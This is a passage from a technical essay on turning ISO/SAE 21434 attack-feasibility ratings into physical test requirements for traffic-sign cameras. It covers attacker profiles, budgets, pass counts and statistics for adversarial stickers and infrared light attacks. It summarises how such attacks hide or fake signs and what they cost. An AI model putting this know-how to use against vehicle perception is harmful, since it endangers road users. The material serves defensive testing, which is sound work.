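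Shen and colleagues also simulated three well-known attacks that hide a stop sign. They combined five speeds from 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h) with three kinds of lighting and three kinds of weather, for 45 conditions. All three attacks were very effective against the detector alone, and one hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. But two never made the car run the stop sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph.

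The main reason was the tracking software, which had registered the sign from further away and kept it in memory when the detector lost it. At 10 mph, the third attack hid the sign for enough consecutive frames that the tracker dropped it. A slow approach therefore helped the attacker here, but a fast one can help against a car that never drops a sign from memory. A tester who doesn't know which design the car uses has to test both slow and fast approaches.

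Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that an attack's result also depends on what the attacker wants the car to do. They tested printed-style patches on three open-source driving programs in a simulator. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane changed the path that the neural network predicted, but in two of the programs other modules overrode the network. With one of these two, the car left its lane only after the researchers switched off the program's GPS-based rules. With the other, the car stayed in its lane even then.

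The stopping result probably overstates what an attacker could achieve, because Wong and colleagues assumed access to the network's weights and turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches. As far as they know, no deployed vehicle uses these programs.

The standard accounts for consequences to the vehicle better than most of the attack literature does, because an attack path has to lead all the way to the damage. If the damage is a collision at a junction, a sticker that changes only the detector's output is an incomplete path. The analyst must also count the effort of defeating the tracker, the map and any second sensor.

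An analyst may take the success rate from a study of a single network and rate only the effort behind that study, which leaves out the rest of the car. Wang and colleagues tested complete cars but judged success by the sign shown on the dashboard, so their results don't show whether a car would have braked. Similarly, a camera supplier can measure missed detections but needs the carmaker to specify how many the rest of the car can tolerate.

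Manufacturers shouldn't rely on the failures of older attacks either. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three existing attacks on four detectors as part of a complete driving system, examined why they fell short, and proposed a new attack designed for the whole system. A tester with expert skill should likewise be free to target the tracker as well as the detector.

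### Who notices the attack?

The five factors include no separate score for whether anyone notices an altered sign. That could count under window of opportunity, because a road crew that notices a sticker will remove it.

That reply works only if someone removes the object in time. Suppose the analyst rates the window as difficult, which adds 10 points, because a bright sticker won't last the day. An attacker who wants a single car to run the stop sign may need only the first half-hour. The analyst should therefore add points for discovery only if someone is likely to remove the object before vehicles have passed it as many times as the attack path requires.

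A driver who notices an attack affects the impact rating, not the feasibility rating. Marchiori and colleagues argue, without measurements, that human drivers can take over at lower levels of automation. A driverless car may have nobody to take over, so Wong and colleagues let their attacker use undisguised patches.

Disguising a pattern also takes effort. Shen and colleagues mention attacks that restrict the pattern to look harmless, which leaves the attacker fewer colours and shapes to work with. The analyst can describe a conspicuous sticker and a disguised one as two attack paths, with more time or expertise for the second. The easiest path normally sets the rating for the threat scenario, so the conspicuous sticker's rating will often apply, provided the sticker stays up long enough. In that case, the analyst has no reason to lower the rating because a pattern is hard to disguise.

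### One sign, many cars

An attacker who opens a control unit affects one vehicle, while an attacker who alters a sign can affect every susceptible vehicle that passes. Altering the sign takes the same effort however many vehicles pass, so the number affected doesn't fit the feasibility rating and most obviously belongs in the impact rating.

This works well for attacks that cause delay. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that leave a vehicle stuck on the road and may block traffic behind it. An analyst might rate the impact of one stranded robotaxi as moderate and that of a junction full of them as major. If feasibility is high, the risk value in the example matrix rises from 3 to 4.

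The impact rating can't reflect the number of exposed vehicles for the most serious attacks. A collision that could kill one person already has a severe impact, and the scale has no higher level for a sign that could cause several such collisions. A manufacturer can record the number of exposed vehicles beside the risk value and use that number to decide which severe risks to treat first, but it won't change the risk value.

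The number of exposed vehicles may also be smaller than the traffic suggests. Both attacks that succeeded for Wang and colleagues worked on the same car model, and neither worked on its speed-limit recognition. The researchers don't identify the model, but they name five candidates. Based on their sales figures, its brand accounted for between 3% and 14% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, and the model itself for less.

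Analysts should also avoid counting the same traffic twice. If the 240 daily passes have already lowered the permitted success rate from 10% to 0.02%, raising the impact for the same traffic would penalise the manufacturer again.

### What does a sum of points hide?

The attack-potential approach adds up the five scores, so a high score on one factor can make up for low scores on the others. The example values make several quite different steps interchangeable. Each of the following adds 3 points:

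- a month of work instead of a week
- an expert instead of a proficient attacker
- a restricted document instead of public information
- a moderate window of opportunity instead of an easy one
- a bespoke device instead of a specialised one

These steps differ greatly in how much they help someone designing a sticker. By the earlier estimate, going from a week to a month allows ten rounds of testing on the car instead of two, while a made-to-order device may not improve a printed sticker at all.

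Low scores on some factors can also outweigh a real obstacle in another. An attack that requires strictly confidential information but little else gets a high feasibility rating, although only a few people could carry it out.

Schröder and Breier found no common measure for steps, seconds and megabytes when they measured their attack on a traffic-sign classifier. They added 10 steps for the attacker's knowledge, 6 for the goal and 5 for aiming at a particular label, for a total of 21. They reported this total alongside the values for time, graphics memory and processor load without combining them.

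They did combine the measures of damage, which are all fractions between 0 and 1, but even this sum is hard to follow. They report a damage value of 4.62, which they say they got by inverting and adding the measures of the network's performance after the attack. The four values in their table give 3.89 when inverted and added, and four such values can never add up to more than 4. A reader who has only the total can't tell where the difference comes from.

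This attack was entirely digital, so nobody had to print a pattern, mount it on a sign or drive past it. The numbers therefore don't measure the effort of a roadside attack, which would require more units, such as square centimetres of vinyl and minutes on site.

The best defence of summing the five factors is that a company with hundreds of attack paths has to rank them somehow. Schröder and Breier also ended with a single verdict, calling the risk critical partly because the attacker needed so little effort. Some substitution between factors is also realistic, since a less skilled attacker with more time may achieve the same result as an expert in a hurry.

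Testers can reduce this problem by using the sum only to decide which attacker profiles to include. They then work from the separate factor levels, so a layman with an expensive device is not treated as an expert. The cutoff for inclusion still depends on the points, so a manufacturer should also include any profile just outside it that it considers realistic.

### What could ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover?

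Safety standards already address some of the missing information. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera being unable to read a sign against a low sun. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard covers the shortcomings of sensors and machine learning but doesn't explicitly mention neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, the most comprehensive guidance on neural networks. Its recommended measures include redundancy and robustness testing.

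ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 could both help with vehicle consequence. A team that has studied what the car does after a missed sign as part of its ISO 21448 work can reuse those scenarios for an attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 stresses how model errors lead to failures of the whole system, a step that most attack studies omit. Robustness tests could also provide a first estimate of the attack's success rate.

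Neither document can replace the security analysis. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so although it covers a sign half hidden by a branch, a sign with an adversarial sticker falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The camera may misread both signs for similar reasons. An engineer can estimate how often branches cover signs, but can't estimate attacks the same way, because an attacker looks for the pattern that works best and puts it where it does the most harm.

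Robustness testing under ISO/PAS 8800 can include hostile patterns, and the results would show how the network reacts to each one. The TARA is still needed to determine which attackers could produce a given pattern, how long they would need, how noticeable it would be at the roadside, and how many cars would be exposed to it.

The combined analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues shows how safety and security teams can share work. It defines the perception module once for both, and its safety half includes misreadings caused by crafted inputs. The safety half also rates whether a driver could still prevent the harm. It assumes that a driver can possibly regain control after a false obstacle but can't help with a crafted input, because cars at Level 4 and above don't fall back on a driver. A test team could similarly share track time between safety and security tests, driving the same route first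 with worn and half-covered signs and then with stickers, and counting missed stops by the same rule.

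## What does a full translation look like for a traffic-sign test?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to test a camera that reads traffic signs. When the camera detects a stop sign, the car shows it on the dashboard and warns the driver. In the threat scenario, an attacker alters the sign, or the light falling on it, and the warning doesn't appear. The example below derives a pass criterion from a target rating for this scenario.

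The factor levels and limits are illustrative. No standard prescribes them, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own. In the tables of attackers and limits, S marks a number from a source, and C marks a number chosen for this example or calculated from chosen ones.

The manufacturer rates the impact as major (C) because a driver who relies on the warning could be badly hurt at the junction. It sets the target at "low or below" (TAF 2), so every attack that needs 19 points or fewer must fail.

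### Four attackers

The points for each level come from the standard's example scale (S). The choice of level for each attacker is C.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Within TAF 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower who prints a published sticker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | Yes |
| Expert who develops a sticker within a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | Yes |
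| Same expert, needing up to six months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | No |
| Expert with a specialised light source at the roadside | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Medium | Yes |

The follower's score assumes a sticker that fools this car is already public. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes plain black and white stickers meant to work in the same position on any street sign, so a layman would not need design software. However, its experiments used Street View images of signs, so they don't show whether the stickers would fool a moving car.

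A published example supports the rating of the one-month expert. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates feasibility as high for an expert who works for 14 days with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access. This attacker scores 10 on the scale in the final standard.

The one-month expert can do everything the follower can, so one test covers both attackers. The tester should still try published stickers on the first day, because they cost almost nothing to print. The light source needs a separate test because its operator has a different window of opportunity.

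These profiles don't cover all of TAF 2. For example, an expert with a month, an easy window and a bespoke device would score 18.

### From profiles to budgets

The next step is to convert each profile into physical limits.

| Limit | Follower | One-month expert | Six-month expert | Light-source expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 1 day (S) | 1 month (S) | 6 months (S) | 1 month (S) |
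| Computing on one graphics processor | None (C) | 720 hours (C) | 4,320 hours (C) | 720 hours (C) |
| Rounds of trial on the car | None (C) | 10 (C) | 60 (C) | 10 (C) |
| Materials and tools | Office printer, paper, vinyl, tape | Office printer, paper, vinyl, tape | Office printer, paper, vinyl, tape | Light source, printed film, tripod, up to $5,000 in total (C) |
| Altered area or exposure | 20% of the sign's face (C) | 20% of the sign's face (C) | 20% of the sign's face (C) | Whole face lit from at least 5 m away (C) |
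| Time on site, in one visit | 5 minutes (C) | 5 minutes (C) | 5 minutes (C) | 15 minutes (C) |
| How long the attack stays active | 24 hours (C) | 24 hours (C) | 24 hours (C) | 15 minutes (C) |
| Attempts at the roadside | 240 passes, no corrections (C) | 240 passes, no corrections (C) | 240 passes, no corrections (C) | 3 passes, with corrections in between (C) |

The 720-hour computing limit is generous. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 27 minutes to generate a printed pattern that cameras mistake for a traffic sign. At that rate, 720 hours would be enough for 1,600 patterns. This is only a rough guide, because their attack creates a false sign instead of hiding a real one, but it suggests that the limit of ten rounds on the car restricts the expert more than the computing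 limit does.

The area limit is a share of the sign because absolute sizes from laboratory tests can mislead. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate close to 80% for patches along the edge of a sign when the attacker has full access to the network. The rate fell with distance, but the test signs were A4 prints. A sign that fills the width of an A4 sheet looks as large from 5 metres as a 90 cm stop sign does from 21 metres. On a 90 cm stop sign, 20% of the face is a little more than the area of two A4 sheets.

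The price limit determines which light sources the tester may use. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected a pattern onto traffic signs with an infrared torch and a printed transparent film. Cameras without an infrared filter pick up the pattern, which people can't see. The equipment cost less than $50. Zimmer and colleagues estimate that attacks with infrared lasers cost thousands of dollars and attacks with infrared projectors cost tens of thousands. A limit of $5,000 therefore allows the torch and probably some lasers, but no infrared projector.

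The tester should first find out whether the car's camera has an infrared filter. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) proposes such filters as a defence against its own attack, which uses a near-infrared display that the attacker can switch remotely. But the paper also presents a prototype that uses visible colours, so light sources still need testing even if the camera has a filter. Its road-sign experiments covered 12 recognition models and distances of up to 20 metres, so the tester would have to measure how the attack performs from further away and on a complete car.

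### A requirement in testable words

A requirement for the one-month expert could read as follows. All numbers are C except the 50 metres, which come from an earlier test.

The tester designs stickers within the limits for the one-month expert and selects the most effective one in up to ten rounds of trial. The tester then fixes it to a stop sign and does not move it again. The car approaches from at least 50 metres away at a constant speed between 30 and 50 km/h, on a dry road in daylight of 10,000 to 30,000 lux. On each of 59 passes, the car must display the stop sign no later than 30 metres before reaching it and keep displaying it until it has passed the sign. The car fails the test if it does not do this on every pass.

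The 50 metres come from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, in which Wang and colleagues began each run beyond the distance at which the car detected an unaltered sign. They measured light levels of 25,000 to 30,000 lux during their tests. They counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car didn't display the sign before passing it.

That criterion is too lenient for a warning. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts after one second and brakes firmly needs about 28 metres to stop, which is why the requirement specifies 30 metres. The choice of criterion can decide the test result. Wang and colleagues measured an older sticker attack on the network it was designed for. It hid the sign in practically every frame at 20 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. By their measure for a complete system with a memory for signs, the attack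 succeeded only 6.6% of the time. But a driver warned 10 metres before the sign at 50 km/h reaches it in 0.7 seconds.

A second set of passes at night would need its own limits. When Ma and colleagues tested their false signs in different lighting, the false stop sign fooled the detector 85.4% of the time on sunny days and 47.8% at night. Their false speed-limit sign fooled it between 96.6% and 98.8% of the time in all conditions. A tester therefore can't infer night results from day results, or one sign's results from another's.

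The test also needs control passes with an unaltered sign under the same conditions. If the car doesn't display the unaltered sign until it is 25 metres away, it can't meet the requirement even without an attack, and the manufacturer has to fix the camera or lower the speed.

### How many passes are enough?

Let p be the probability that the attack succeeds on a single pass. If the passes are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

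p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 59, the bound is 4.95%. A bound of 1% requires 299 passes. The table also includes plans that allow one successful attack. Each pass is assumed to take three minutes.

| Upper bound on the success rate | Successful attacks allowed | Passes needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 3 hours |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | 24 hours |

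Plans that allow no successful attacks need the fewest passes, but they often fail a good car. If the attack's true success rate is 1% per pass, the car has only a 55% chance of completing 59 passes without a successful attack. With 93 passes and one successful attack allowed, its chance of meeting the limit rises to 76%.

The manufacturer must choose the plan before the first pass. If it could start with the 59-pass plan and, after one successful attack, add 34 passes to switch to the 93-pass plan, a car on which the attack succeeds 5% of the time would have a 7.5% chance of passing the test, instead of the intended 5% at most.

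With 240 passes a day, even a success rate of 5% means that 12 cars miss the sign on average.

### Why 59 passes of one sticker are not 59 attacks

Passes can depend on each other because of the car or the sticker. The car's memory is the easier problem. Three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues examined kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared. Ma and colleagues therefore moved the car away from the site after each pass and made sure its memory had cleared. A tester can check this by removing the sign and driving past the same spot.

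Even with the memory cleared, all 59 passes use the same sticker, with the same pattern, print and position. They therefore show how often that sticker works, but little about the other stickers the expert could have made.

Results from commercial cars suggest that this effect is strong. Wang and colleagues found that each combination of attack, sign and car they tried either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. If every run had had the same independent 6.67% chance of success (the overall rate), the probability of this pattern would have been about 0.2%. Success evidently depended much more on the combination than on the individual run.

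Simulated results allow a rough estimate for stickers. In one experiment by Hamon and Junklewitz, the success rate across pairs of true and false sign labels averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, and the choice of pair was the main source of variance. Treating each pair as a different sticker gives a correlation between passes of the same sticker of

ρ = 0.34² / (0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.55.

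If the tester makes m passes with each sticker and n passes in total, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent passes.

| Stickers | Passes per sticker | Total passes | Equivalent independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 16 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 29 |
| 59 | 1 | 59 | 59 |

The correlation on a real car could be quite different, because these patterns came from an attack with full access to a research network. But the effect would be in the same direction, so the tester learns more about the range of possible attacks by using many stickers with few passes each.

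An attacker would use the best sticker rather than a random one, so the tester should too. The requirement therefore separates a search from a final set of passes. During the search, the tester tries many stickers a few times each. The 59 final passes then put an upper bound on the success rate of the best sticker found.

The number 59 is also useful for the search. Suppose one in twenty of the stickers that the expert could make fools the car every time. A tester who tries ten stickers has a 60% chance of finding no sticker that does. Trying 59 different stickers reduces that chance to just under 5%. Six stickers in each of the ten rounds makes 60.

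Ma and colleagues also drove past the same printed pattern ten times for each arrangement of car, sign and position. Their overall success rate of 97% on two production cars is good evidence that these particular patterns were reliable, but a tester can't infer from it what share of newly generated patterns would work.

### What happens if one level is wrong?

An analyst could reasonably have chosen some of the levels differently. Moving one factor of one attacker up or down by one level gives 31 variants of the four profiles, and 15 of them have a different feasibility rating. None of the 15 involves the follower, whose score is too low for one step to change the rating. For TAF 2, a change matters only if it moves the attacker across the 19-point limit, which happens in 7 of the 31 variants.

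The table shows the most instructive changes.

| Changed level | Sum | Rating | Should the physical limits change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month expert: restricted knowledge | 14 | Medium, was high | Not at the roadside, but the tester gets the documents |
| One-month expert: moderate window | 14 | Medium, was high | Only if the attacker's access to the sign is really worse |
| One-month expert: specialised equipment | 15 | Medium, was high | Yes, the tester may use better materials |
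| One-month expert: up to six months | 24 | Low, was high | Not at the roadside, but the tester gets 60 rounds instead of 10 |
| Light-source expert: multiple experts | 20 | Low, was medium | Not at the roadside, but the tester may build a better device |
| Light-source expert: standard equipment | 14 | Medium, as before | Not if the device is the same |
| Light-source expert: easy window | 15 | Medium, as before | Yes, the light may stay on for up to 24 hours |

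The last row is the most important for the test because the car is exposed to the light for almost a hundred times as long, yet the rating stays the same. In the second row, the rating may change only because two analysts understand "window of opportunity" differently, while the sticker on the road does not change. The tester should therefore change a physical limit only when something about the attacker has changed.

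The device that Zimmer and colleagues built casts doubt on two of the light-source expert's levels. It consists of an off-the-shelf torch and a printed film, so standard equipment (0) is more accurate than specialised (4). It measures about 10 × 10 × 20 cm, takes a few tens of seconds to set up and fits behind a bush or junction box, so an attacker who leaves it there has an easy window of opportunity. With both changes, the sum is 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, and the feasibility rating rises from medium to high.

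However, the same study also assumes that the attacker can see the recognition model's confidence scores, for instance through a debug interface. If the analyst counts that access as restricted knowledge (3) and keeps the other original levels, the sum rises from 18 to 21 and the TAF 2 test no longer includes the attack. If the analyst also rates the equipment as standard, the sum falls to 17 and the test includes the attack again. The manufacturer shouldn't exclude this attack because of a single disputed level.

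Changing one factor at a time can also understate an error, because the factors are connected. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* compares two attackers, only one of whom needs the vehicle's confidential design data. For the attacker who doesn't need it, the sum is 13 points lower, at 8, and the feasibility is high instead of low. Confidential knowledge accounts for only 7 of those points, so the other 6 must come from other factors that also became easier. A leaked description of the camera's network might similarly reduce the time and skill an attacker needs.

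Choosing another scale can even reverse the order of the attackers. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated published attacks on cameras in their *SoK* on image processing in autonomous vehicles. They left out elapsed time, used the distance between attacker and vehicle as the window, and gave 11 points to attacks that need full knowledge of the system. Without elapsed time, the one-month and six-month experts are the same attacker. If the sticker's designer needs the network's weights and the light-source expert doesn't, and both work within 10 metres, their scores are

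6 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 18 for the sticker, which is medium, and

6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 11 for the light source, which is high.

In the main example, the light source is the harder attack. The ratings by Kühr and colleagues follow the order of their own scale. All five attacks on the physical scene that they rated high-risk used projectors, lasers or other light, while they rated several printed patterns and stickers low-risk. A test budget that leaves out time is hard to justify, though, because it gives the tester no basis for limiting preparation.

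Abouelnaga and Jakobs list 10 points for up to six months. With that value, the six-month expert would score 17 and belong in the test.

The impact rating can have the same effect. If a missed sign could kill someone, the impact would be severe and the target would be TAF 3. The limit for TAF 3 is 24 points, which equals the six-month expert's score, so the tester would have to allow 60 rounds of trial even though the attacker has not changed.

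### When somebody publishes the six-month attack

Suppose the car passes the TAF 2 test, and a year later an expert publishes a sticker that took six months to develop, along with the print file and a photograph of its position on the sign. A layman can now repeat the attack in a day, so its score falls from 24 to 1 and its feasibility rises from low to high. If the impact is major, the risk value rises from 2 to 4.

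The score would still fall to about 5 if the expert published only working code, or to about 11 if the expert published only a paper. Both scores are well within TAF 2, so the manufacturer can't wait until someone publishes a finished print file.

Besides publication, Breier and Hou name two events that reopen a decision about hardware: a change in the architecture or attacker profiles, and a new entry in the manufacturer's inventory of keys or security decisions. They expect the manufacturer to notice publications through cybersecurity monitoring for as long as it supports the vehicle. For a camera, a new version of the recognition network should also reopen the decision.

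The new test begins with 59 passes of the published sticker, printed and placed as described. If the car displays the stop sign in time on every pass, the tester tries variations of the sticker within the budget of an expert with one month. The first test didn't start from the published sticker, so its ten rounds of trial don't show what an expert could now achieve in the same time.

If the car misses the sign even once, it fails the test, and the manufacturer may retrain the network. The earlier results then describe a network that the car no longer runs, so the tester has to repeat the 59 passes each for the published sticker, the best new sticker, the light source and the unaltered sign. At three minutes each, these 236 passes take about 12 hours. The search for the best new sticker takes another month, because the earlier stickers were designed to fool the old network.
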